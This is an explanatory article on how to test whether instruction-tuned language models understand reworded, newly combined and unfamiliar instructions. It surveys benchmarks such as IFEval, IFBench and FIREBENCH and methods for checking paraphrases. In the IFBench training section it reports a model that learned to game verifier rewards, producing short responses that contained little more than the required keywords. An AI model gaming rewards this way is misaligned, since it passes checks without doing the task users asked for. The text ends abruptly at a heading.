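# Testing whether instruction-tuned language models understand reworded and newly combined instructions

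## What the test has to distinguish

Instruction tuning is further training of a large language model on written requests paired with good responses, so that it follows requests. The earlier and much larger stage, pretraining, teaches a model only to predict the next piece of text. A pretrained model given "Translate this sentence into French" may well continue with another exercise of the same kind, because many web pages do. After instruction tuning, it usually translates the sentence, but it is less clear whether it acts on what the request means or responds to wordings and formats it has seen before.

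The first large experiments seemed to support the view that models use the meaning of instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and recast 62 existing language datasets as instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, which were fixed wordings with slots for the content, and grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. Before testing the model on a cluster, they held out the whole cluster from instruction tuning, so the model had seen no tuning examples of that type of task. They expected that a model tuned this way "will learn to follow instructions and do so even for unseen tasks". With the best-scoring template for each dataset, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger but untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

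Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, collected prompt wordings from 36 contributors and used them to train T0. The model is about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3 but matched or exceeded it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Training on more wordings per dataset also made T0's scores depend less on the wording of the test prompt. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, outscored OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on 119 unseen English tasks, measured by textual overlap with reference answers.

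The optimistic reading is that if a model has had no practice at a type of task, only the instruction can tell it what to do, so a model that succeeds must have used the instruction. Wei and colleagues supported this argument by removing the instructions from training, after which scores on held-out tasks fell sharply. But one of the two models they trained this way was first given instructions during the test, so the unfamiliar format could explain part of its drop. A more serious problem is that instructions often list the permitted answers, and a model can score better by using that list without understanding the instruction.

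Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a small version of Tk-Instruct on one example per training task, and its accuracy on unseen classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. A program that guessed at random among the permitted answers scored 42.6%, so most of the gain could have come from learning to give an answer of the right form. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52%, which guessing does not explain. Kung and Peng tried no model above 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a model can succeed on an unseen task while missing most of what the instruction said. Sanh and colleagues had recognized this problem in 2021 and declined to say why prompts helped.

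### One output, two explanations

Two models receive a news article and the request "Summarise this in at most 50 words". One treats the number as an upper limit and returns 43 words. The other was trained on thousands of requests that begin "Summarise this in", nearly all with a two-sentence response, so it writes two sentences whatever number follows. Here, those two sentences also come to 43 words. The second model is template matching, which means it responds to a familiar wording instead of to what the instruction means. The two summaries could be identical, so they can't be used to tell the models apart. Repeating the request with a hundred more articles would not help, since both models would keep passing.

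The difference appears only when the request varies, so it makes sense to define understanding by how the model responds to that variation. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) similarly defines understanding a subject as answering questions about it satisfactorily, and since there are too many questions to ask, a tester draws a sample. For an instruction *i*, let C(*i*) be the set of outputs that count as correct. A model understands *i*, in the operational sense used from here on, to the extent that its output stays correct when the instruction is reworded, changes when the meaning changes, and remains correct in new combinations of instructions and in other formats.

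A rewording counts as a paraphrase if it leaves C(*i*) unchanged. "Boil this down for me, fifty words being the limit" is one, and a model that understood the original should succeed on it about as often. The two-sentence model may do so too, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a model that ignores it. A model might also have a stored habit for this second wording, if its training covered enough wordings.

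Changing the meaning exposes a model that ignores the instruction. A contrast instruction is worded much like the original but requires a different output, as in "Summarise this in more than 50 words". No summary can satisfy both requests, so the two-sentence model must fail one of them. ("At most 20 words" would make a poor contrast, because a 15-word summary satisfies both it and the original.) But a model could pass the original and the contrast with a cruder trick, writing at length whenever the instruction contains "more than". It would fail only on "no more than 50 words", which contains those words but means the same as the original request. Detecting this trick therefore requires a paraphrase and a contrast together.

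New combinations of instructions help test whether a model is relying on memorised prompts. A held-out pair consists of two instructions that each occurred in training but never in the same prompt, such as the word limit and "use no commas". If there were 25 kinds of instruction with ten wordings each, a model that had memorised whole prompts would need 250 entries for single instructions, 30,000 for pairs and 2.3 million for triples, even before the numbers inside the instructions varied. Success on new pairs is therefore hard to attribute to memorised prompts, but it could still come from separate habits, one for brevity and one for avoiding commas. Failure is also ambiguous, because two demands are harder to meet than one, even for a person who understands both.

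A tester can also change the format, either by showing four finished summaries and asking which one keeps to the limit, or by moving the limit from the sentence to a settings field. A model that understands the limit should handle either format. But a model that habitually picks the shortest option would also score well on the four summaries. Conversely, a model may choose correctly and be marked wrong because the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text before scoring, searches the wrong part of the text.

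A model can satisfy any one of the predictions with a shortcut, but a shortcut that works for one can fail another. Ignoring changes in wording helps a model with paraphrases but makes it fail on contrasts, and if it relies on cue words to handle the contrasts, a well-chosen paraphrase will expose that. All four predictions therefore need to be tested on the same requirements. A set of habits that passed all four tests would have to track the meaning of the request so closely that calling it template matching would explain very little.

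### IFEval and what its score measures

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that many later experiments build on. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more requirements, or checkable demands on the output. Of the 25 kinds of requirement, some set a number of words, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require or forbid certain words, or specify a reply in a given language, entirely in lower case, or without commas. Each kind has a verifier, a short program that checks whether an output meets the requirement, so scoring needs neither human raters nor a second model as judge.

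Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three random requirements to a basic task. They had a language model remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked the results by hand. They added the rephrasing because without it, they wrote, it would be hard to tell whether a model was good at an instruction or only at "a certain phrasing of the instruction". The concern is valid, but rephrasing only partly addresses it, because it varies the wording across different prompts. Measuring the effect of wording requires testing the same prompt in several wordings.

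IFEval reports accuracy by prompt, where the response must meet every requirement in the prompt, and by single requirement. Strict scoring runs the verifier on the unmodified response. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions, the original and seven others that drop the first line, the last line, the asterisks used for bold type, or some combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. This avoids failing a correct answer because it opens with "Sure, here it is", but it can also accept a response that is one line too long. On strict scoring, the GPT-4 of late 2023 satisfied 76.9% of prompts and 83.6% of requirements, while PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, satisfied 43.1% and 55.8%. Both models are now outdated, but the benchmark is still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports it beside the newer IFBench, which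 has 58 kinds of requirement, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) mentions an extension to French, Japanese and Spanish.

One sample prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with the instruction "Use less than 487 words". The sample response is about a dozen words long, so it passes, but a model that ignored the limit would also pass.

This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the idea to psychology in the 1950s, when researchers needed to know whether a questionnaire measured a personality trait that can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Of the 445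 benchmark papers its 29 reviewers examined, only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The paper advises benchmark builders to measure only the phenomenon, which for instruction following means separating out the effects of layout, background knowledge and answer extraction. It also suggests including the same item in several phrasings.

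Exams for people can skip checking neighbouring cases because people misunderstand in few and predictable ways. Someone who can define a rhyme scheme can normally recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether that holds for seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. They also misjudged roughly 27% of ready-made examples, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Whatever the rates, one good answer supports a general conclusion about a person only because of what we already know about people. A tester who lacks that knowledge about a model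 has to check the neighbouring cases directly.

### Whether behaviour can show understanding at all

Some philosophers and linguists would object that no pattern of outputs amounts to understanding. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible stretch of conversation. It would behave intelligently just by looking up replies, so in Block's view intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself. Shieber (2015), in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, calculated in reply that, because space and time can hold only so much information, such a machine could keep up an open conversation for only a few seconds. That seems a good answer to Block's machine, but it gives less reason to rule out lookup when a model with a great many templates faces a short, predictable benchmark.

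A different objection concerns training. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give a related thought a mathematical form. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about meaning that remains after the utterance splits in two:

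H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is ambiguity that persists even for a listener who shares the context, and I(M; C | U) is what only the context can resolve. With a finite number |M| of possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one from the utterance alone obeys

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. No amount of training text raises this ceiling. It matters a good deal for a builder's shout of "Slab!", which might be a request, a warning or an answer. For "at most 50 words" it hardly matters, because the words leave almost no doubt about the limit. H(M | U) is then close to zero and the bound permits nearly perfect recovery. Requirements that a program can check are mostly of this kind, so a test built on them largely avoids the objection, at the price of leaving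 out the requests where intention is hard to read.

Others think it is a mistake to demand more than competent use. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points to a five-year-old who speaks very well but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Evidence from inside the models has since complicated both positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews work that finds internal representations of single concepts, which are stable across languages and causally affect the output, alongside shallow heuristics in the same network. If that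 is right, a model may act on the meaning of one request and match a template for the next, so it would be a mistake to judge the model as a whole.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the philosophical dispute "partly a dispute about words". A behavioural test doesn't need to settle that part. It can refute the explanation that a model is only matching templates, because template matching predicts particular failures and the test shows whether they occur. It cannot establish that a model means anything by its output, or that its processing resembles a person's. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, ran such a test using rules for invented languages. They described the rules in prose, gave no example outputs, and chose rules for which familiar word patterns would often lead to a wrong answer.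 Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns cannot be the whole explanation, but they do not claim that the models have human-like understanding. Their results show that some models go beyond surface patterns some of the time. Measuring how often a given model does so with everyday requests requires knowing which wordings it has already encountered.

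## Deciding what counts as new to the model

Whether an instruction is new to a model depends on what that model was trained on. "At most 50 words" would be new to a model tuned only on translation but not to one tuned on thousands of word limits. Before writing test items, a tester has to find out what the training data contained and decide how far the items should depart from it. The table shows six possible departures, using the word limit as the example.

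| Level of novelty | What training contained | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "at most 50 words" | "fifty words being the limit" |
| New number | word limits between 100 and 500 | "at most 50 words" |
| New kind of requirement | limits on sentences and paragraphs, never on words | "at most 50 words" |
| New category | rules about keywords, layout and capital letters, nothing about length | "at most 50 words" |
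| New combination | the word limit and "use no commas", in separate prompts | both in one prompt |
| New format | the limit as a sentence in the request | the limit in a settings field, or a choice among finished summaries |

Tests get further from the training data as they progress from new wording to new categories. Combination and format are separate dimensions, since a tester can combine two familiar requirements or put an unfamiliar one in an unfamiliar format. "New" also has to mean new to the stages of training that taught the model to follow requests, because pretraining text is full of essay questions and magazine guidelines with word limits, so a benchmark is never a large model's first exposure to the idea of a word limit.

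Results at one level can be a poor guide to results at another. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on data built from 433 of IFEval's prompts improved from 71.2% to 90.7% on the other 108, which were new prompts with familiar kinds of requirement. On IFBench, where the kinds of requirement were also new, the same model improved only from 26.5% to 32.0%. Training removed about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and less than a tenth of those on IFBench. IFBench is also harder, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

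An instruction might be new to the model even if only a number in it has changed. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a word count and varied that count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was highly sensitive to the number, and that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. The model might depend on familiar round numbers. But with 48 prompts per setting, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so results for neighbouring counts will differ somewhat by chance. Comparing all the multiples of 100 with all the counts in between would be a better test.

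Dong and colleagues also wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt, some with new wording, some with a changed number or task and some with an added distraction. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of them. This drop doesn't by itself show that the variants were harder, because a model that passed each version 95.9% of the time, with unrelated failures, would pass all ten only 66% of the time.

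### Three ways to secure novelty

The most direct way to check whether an instruction is new to a model is to use a model whose training data anyone can search. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training, including a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A tester can search this material for a test item, its template and its obvious paraphrases. The search has to cover more than the instruction-tuning data, because the developers also deliberately included instructions in a middle training stage of 100 billion tokens.

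A search can show whether an exact wording is present, but it can't show that an idea is absent, because no search term finds every text that asks someone to be brief. Ettinger and colleagues describe another sign of contamination, meaning test material in the training data. If a benchmark has leaked into an earlier stage of training, later training with spurious rewards can improve the score as much as training that rewards correct answers. A tester can check for this by rewarding answers at random and seeing whether the score still rises. The main limitation of open models is that they are not the strongest, so results on them are only indirect evidence about closed systems.

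A tester can also fine-tune two copies of a model on data that differ only in whether they include a particular requirement. The difference between the copies' scores is then the effect of including it. This method gives the best evidence about cause, although the tester still has no control over pretraining and can usually train only small models.

The second copy is essential because scores can rise for unrelated reasons. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on mathematics problems. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 points on IFBench, though it had practised none of the requirements. The share of IFEval prompts it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points, so it had become more consistent without solving a wider range of prompts. A tester who had trained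 a model on a few requirements, with no comparison copy, could mistake a similar rise in single-attempt success for generalisation.

For closed models, the only option is to write new items. If nobody has published an item, the model can't have memorised it, so success is good evidence of generalisation to new prompts. It is weaker evidence of generalisation to new kinds of requirement, because the developer may have trained the model on a private list that includes the same kind. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester doesn't know what the training data contained or how well the model would have done after training on similar items. New items also become less useful once they are public and developers start training on similar ones.

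### IFBench's new requirements

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) created IFBench, a set of new test items, and also ran training experiments, which they report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They wrote 58 kinds of requirement to go beyond IFEval's 25, drawing partly on what users had tried with chatbots. These range from ordinary requirements, such as keeping the number of words between two given values, to puzzle-like ones, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or writing two statements for every question.

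They attached most of these requirements to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, using only requests left out of the public release. Annotators then checked that each requirement suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two requirements each, and it uses strict and loose scoring much as IFEval does. In a separate multi-turn version, the model first answers the request, then receives the requirement and has to rewrite its answer.

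When IFBench appeared, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, while some models with only 2 billion parameters were already above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's small set of requirements, meaning that they had learned those requirements without learning to follow requirements in general. Scores that Ettinger and colleagues published later in 2025 show the same gap:

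| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |

Apart from Olmo 3.1, these models are within 1.2 points of each other on IFEval but as much as 26 points apart on IFBench. IFBench therefore measures something that IFEval misses. It could be the ability to handle unfamiliar requirements, but it could also be the ability to count and plan, which IFEval tests much less.

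Scores have risen considerably since then. On the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.13% after training aimed at instruction following. The best models can evidently now meet most of IFBench's requirements, but it is less clear that those requirements are still new to them.

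One reason for doubt is IFTrain, a set of 29 further kinds of requirement that Pyatkin and colleagues released for training. Its published list overlaps with IFBench's, although they meant to keep the training and test requirements separate. Both lists include, in nearly the same words, a requirement to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other requirements are closely related, such as copying a stretch of text located by counting characters in IFTrain and by counting words in IFBench. The IFBench score of a model trained on IFTrain therefore combines results on requirements that are new to the model to different degrees.

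### What training on some requirements does for others

In their experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a verifier checks them, and training makes the passing responses more likely. Their main run raised the model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, which tests kinds of requirement that were in the training data, and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training on some kinds of requirement therefore helped with others, though the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

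To test how models handle new numbers in instructions, researchers trained them on values that were disjoint from the test range, the same as it, or from a wider range that included it. For example, a limit on the number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in disjoint training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Disjoint training consistently gave the lowest IFEval scores. Training on the wider range did about as well as training on the same range, and often better.

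Many chatbot answers are shorter than 30 sentences anyway, so a model can satisfy "at most 30 sentences" even if the instruction has no effect on its answer. Training on such an instruction teaches little about limits of any size, so a model that then fails on other limits has not necessarily learned particular numbers instead of the idea of a limit. A fairer test would interleave the ranges, for example by training on limits of 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 sentences and testing on 6 to 10 and 16 to 20.

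They also left out whole categories of requirement from the training, one at a time. IFEval scores fell most when they left out the length or keyword requirements. Leaving out letter case or layout made almost no difference, and the model still reached about 89.7%. This may be partly because the model needed less practice in those categories. Before this training, it already met 94.2% of the layout requirements and 82.9% of those on letter case, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. The figures for letter case and keywords are close, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, anyone who omits a category should report how well the model handled it before training.

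In another set of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues started with IFTrain's 29 kinds of requirement and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest when all 25 were added, while IFBench scores changed less. Training seems to help most with the kinds of requirement it includes, although the researchers also found that a larger and more varied set improved generalisation. Using up to five or six requirements in each training prompt also helped, even though the test prompts had no more than three.

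Older experiments with artificial tasks suggest why variety matters. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each instruction was a rule such as "replace *ab* with *xyz*", which the model had to apply to the first match in a string. The training set always had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

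When some of the rules did not apply to their strings, models trained on only a few rules learned to copy the input unchanged every time. They would have scored perfectly on a test that included only cases where the rule did not apply.

The rules also had to be of different kinds. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the letters in the rules to one regular pattern, such as repeated letters, the models scored zero on less regular rules. Models trained on a mix of three such patterns could generalise, provided there were enough rules. A follow-up on Llama-2, a pretrained model, also found that more varied instructions helped. The threshold of 400 should not be carried over to today's models, which already understand English before instruction tuning. Still, a test report should give the number of different instructions in training as well as the number of examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning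 Data?* (2026) found that training on small, carefully selected subsets improved knowledge and answer quality but not IFEval scores, which were higher with the full dataset.

A model can score higher on new requirements without getting better at doing what people ask. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. Its score rose by 16 points on IFBench but fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, which uses criteria written by experts. The median length of its responses to validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses that earned high rewards contained little more than the required keywords. IFBench's verifiers can't detect this because they don't check whether the response does the task.

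The loss is avoidable. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that a broader training mix raised the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8% and the AdvancedIF score from 45.5% to 62.9%. Testing on a second benchmark that scores the content of the response is an easy way to tell these outcomes apart.

### Whether a low score shows overfitting

IFBench is almost certainly harder than IFEval even for a model that has practised neither, so a low IFBench score does not by itself show overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging requirements in IFBench. A person who had never heard of either benchmark would find it much easier to avoid commas, as in IFEval, than to alternate words with odd and even numbers of syllables, as in IFBench. A model that was bad at counting would also do well on IFEval and poorly on IFBench, even if it had memorised nothing.

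Some of their results suggest that difficulty explains part of the gap. In three model families, they compared two training setups. One started from a pretrained model and used a prompt asking it to reason before answering, and the other started from an already tuned model. The reasoning versions did worse on IFEval but better on IFBench. For Qwen2.5, the reasoning version scored 87.8% on IFEval, against 89.1% for the other version, and 53.7% on IFBench, against 45.9%. This pattern fits the difficulty explanation because reasoning should help more with a hard requirement than with recalling a familiar one. But the versions also differed in their starting point and permitted length, so this evidence is only suggestive.

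The same confound affects other new benchmarks, because their builders usually want them to be hard as well as new. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) dropped requirements such as writing entirely in capitals because models often passed them 90–100% of the time. *ComplexIF* (2026) keeps a task only if a strong model can meet every requirement in it, which rules out impossible tasks but doesn't make the rest as easy as IFEval's. As *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out, requirements differ in difficulty, so a new sample can change the score just because its mix of requirements is different.

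A model's accuracy on new instructions can depend heavily on how difficult they are. Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, studied this with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe sets of strings. The formula *a\*b* describes any number of *a*'s followed by a *b*. They trained a version of the language model T5 to decide whether a string matched a formula, and tested it only on formulas absent from training. The model was less accurate on formulas that matched many different strings, combined many operations, or required it to track whether a count was odd or even. On a dataset built from such hard cases, it reached at least 90% accuracy on only 65.6% of the new formulas. When the test formulas also differed systematically from the training ones, that share fell to between 11% and 24%.

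To isolate the effect of novelty, a tester needs requirements that are equally difficult but differ in whether training included them. One method is difficulty matching, in which the tester estimates how hard each requirement is without practice by giving it to people or to a model tuned on none of the requirements. The tester then pairs each familiar requirement with a new one of the same difficulty and compares the target model's scores within each pair. Scores from commercial models are unsuitable for the matching. If those models were trained on IFEval's requirements, the requirements will look easier than they are, and matching on such scores would hide the effect of novelty.

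A tester who can train models has another option, which is to swap the training sets. Split the requirements into sets A and B, tune one copy of a model on A and another on B, and test both copies on both sets. Let *s*(X | Y) be the score on set X after training on set Y. The gap between familiar and new requirements for the copy trained on A is then the sum of a novelty effect *N* and a difficulty effect *D*:

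*s*(A | A) − *s*(B | A) = *N* + *D*

*N* = ½ [*s*(A | A) − *s*(A | B) + *s*(B | B) − *s*(B | A)]

*D* = ½ [*s*(A | A) + *s*(A | B) − *s*(B | A) − *s*(B | B)]

*N* is the average difference between scores on the same requirements with and without training on them, while *D* is the difference between scores on the two sets, averaged over both copies. Suppose the copy trained on A scores 90% on A and 60% on B, and the copy trained on B scores 80% on A and 75% on B. Novelty accounts for 12.5 points of the first copy's 30-point gap, and difficulty accounts for the other 17.5. Attributing the whole gap to overfitting would make the effect look more than twice as large as it is. Pyatkin and colleagues never trained on the full set of IFBench requirements, so their results can't be divided in this way.

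### A familiar format with one change

Changing a small detail of a familiar requirement can make it new while leaving its difficulty almost the same. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) does this with answer formats. Many mathematics datasets mark the final answer with `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. FIREBENCH tests this format and a variant with square brackets, `\boxed[ ]`. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct, the two best models on format, both scored 100% with the familiar version, but with square brackets GPT-4.1 scored 53% and Qwen3 scored 73%.

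Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to memorise particular formats rather than learn to follow formatting instructions in general. Their evidence is stronger than the gap between IFEval and IFBench, because typing a square bracket is no harder than typing a curly one. Reasoning did not help either. Of the three models FIREBENCH tested with and without reasoning, two scored slightly lower on format with it, and Qwen3 235B dropped from 65.6% without it to 39.9% with it. If these failures came from difficulty, reasoning should have reduced them.

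Unfamiliarity may still not be the only cause. The square-bracket version looks like a mistake for the usual command, so a model might "correct" it, or the habit of writing curly brackets might be too strong. *Inverse IFEval* similarly found that even strong models often kept to the trained pattern when given eight types of instruction that go against training conventions. Adding an equally simple format that resembles no common one, such as putting the answer between two percent signs, would help identify the cause. If models handled the percent signs well but still failed on `\boxed[ ]`, the problem would be interference from a familiar template, which a test made only of wholly unfamiliar formats would miss.

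## Writing and checking held-out paraphrases

A new wording is the smallest departure from training, but even a slight rewording can easily change what the instruction requires. A paraphrase has to leave the set of correct outputs C(*i*) unchanged, so the tester should write down that set before rewording the instruction. If a program can check the requirement, the verifier and its settings define the set. For "at least 400 words", the setting is a minimum of 400, and the tester also has to decide whether a title counts toward the total and whether "well-known" is one word or two.

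The original instruction may not match its verifier, and rewording it then copies the fault into every paraphrase. Dong and colleagues corrected nearly fifty of IFEval's 541 prompts for faults of this kind. One prompt required the letter *o* at least six times, while the verifier accepted only responses with fewer than six. Others contained incompatible requirements, such as repeating a request that contained commas while using no commas.

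Some requirements also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Several IFEval prompts tell the model to repeat the question word for word before answering it. If the tester rewords the question, the correct output changes too, so the old verifier will fail a model that copies the new question. Dong and colleagues avoided this by leaving the sentence to be repeated unchanged.

### How a faulty paraphrase passes for a model failure

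Suppose a tester rewords "at least 400 words" as "about 400 words" and keeps the verifier, which still checks for a minimum of 400.

| Length of response | Under "at least 400 words" | Under "about 400 words" | Unchanged verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 words | wrong | right | fails it |
| 410 words | right | right | passes it |
| 700 words | right | wrong | passes it |

A model that understands both instructions will write well over 400 words for the original and aim close to 400 for the rewording. If its lengths fall evenly on either side of 400, half of its responses to the rewording will fail, and the tester will record a loss of up to 50 points from the change of wording. A model that ignores length limits and always writes 700 words loses no points, so the faulty item favours a model that the test should have caught over one that understood both instructions.

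A slip in a paraphrase matters more when it affects common outputs. "More than 400 words" differs from "at least 400 words" only for a response of exactly 400 words, which is rare. But "more than three bullet points" is a bad substitute for "at least three", because exactly three is probably the most common response.

A tester can change the number or the relation as long as they also change the verifier. In one example, Dong and colleagues changed "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". They classed the result as a changed requirement and gave the verifier new settings. A prompt like this tests whether the model can handle a related instruction, so its score should not be counted in the paraphrase results.

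### Checking that the correct outputs stay the same

One way to check a rewording is to show it, without the original, to someone who has not seen the item and ask them to fill in the verifier's settings. If the original requires at least 400 words, the rewording preserves that requirement if they write "minimum 400", but not if they write "between 360 and 440". The tester can also prepare a few responses close to the limit, such as 395, 400 and 405 words long, and ask whether each one satisfies the rewording. The answers should match the verifier's, since a rewording can be too strict as well as too loose.

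Checking thousands of items this way is expensive, so Dong and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, with the verifier's code included in its prompt. The code matters because it shows exactly what will pass. They told the checker to reject an item unless it met three conditions:

- The prompt states every requirement in the verifier's settings.
- A response in the format that the prompt requests can pass the code.
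- Nothing else in the prompt contradicts the requirements.

During development, the checker caught 898 of 900 items in which another model had planted faults. It then caught 2,997 of another 3,000. These rates are impressive for planted faults, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checker catches accidental faults, which are probably subtler.

A strict check can also bias the test in the opposite direction. Dong and colleagues told their checker to treat an item as invalid by default, which is a sensible way to remove faulty items. But if the checker rejects unusual rewordings more often than plain ones, the remaining items will stay close to the original wording, and models will appear less sensitive to wording than they are. Reading a sample of the rejected items would show whether this is happening.

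### Writing rewordings that are far enough from the original

People and language models tend to produce different rewordings. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing. For each task, twelve students each wrote one instruction in their own words. This gives natural variety, but the writers may add details that the original instruction lacked or drop details it included.

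Paraphrases written by a language model are cheaper and easier to control. Dong and colleagues instructed their model to keep every number, threshold and formatting rule and to add no information. But a model may reword everything except the requirement being tested. In their published example, a blog post about "the best way" to sleep well becomes an article on "the best strategies", but the requirement is still "at least 400 words". A tested model that had only learned how to respond to that phrase could pass both versions. "Don't stop before you reach 400 words" would be a better test of whether it understands the requirement.

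For this reason, the tester should measure distance separately for the task and for the requirement. A simple measure is the share of the requirement's original words that the paraphrase keeps. The sleep example keeps all four, while "with 400 words as the minimum" keeps only two. Word overlap is crude, because "at least 400" and "at most 400" share most of their words but mean opposite things. It is useful only after the check on correct outputs, for sorting valid paraphrases by how far they are from the original wording.

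Sun and colleagues instead measured distance inside the model, between the representation a new instruction produced at the start of the answer and the one produced by the nearest training instruction. Greater distance went with a larger loss of accuracy, but the relationship was weak (p = 0.08). Dong and colleagues tested whether success could be predicted from a prompt's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Perplexity scored 0.497 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is slight evidence against the idea that these models fail mainly on unfamiliar wording. But a prompt's perplexity also depends on its topic, which could hide an effect of the few words that state the requirement.

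The number of rewordings affects what a test can detect. When Dong and colleagues required success on every version, adding rewordings made the test steadily harder up to about sixteen versions. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked about equally reliable with a few versions, but GPT-4.1-mini did better with more.

Testers should keep everything else about the test fixed, including the verifier, the choice of strict or loose scoring, and the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before the user's request. Dong and colleagues found that describing an imaginary user in the system prompt could lower success on all ten versions by up to 8.2%. If a tester changed the system prompt along with the wording, that loss would look like an effect of the paraphrase.

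### Early evidence from seen and unseen wordings

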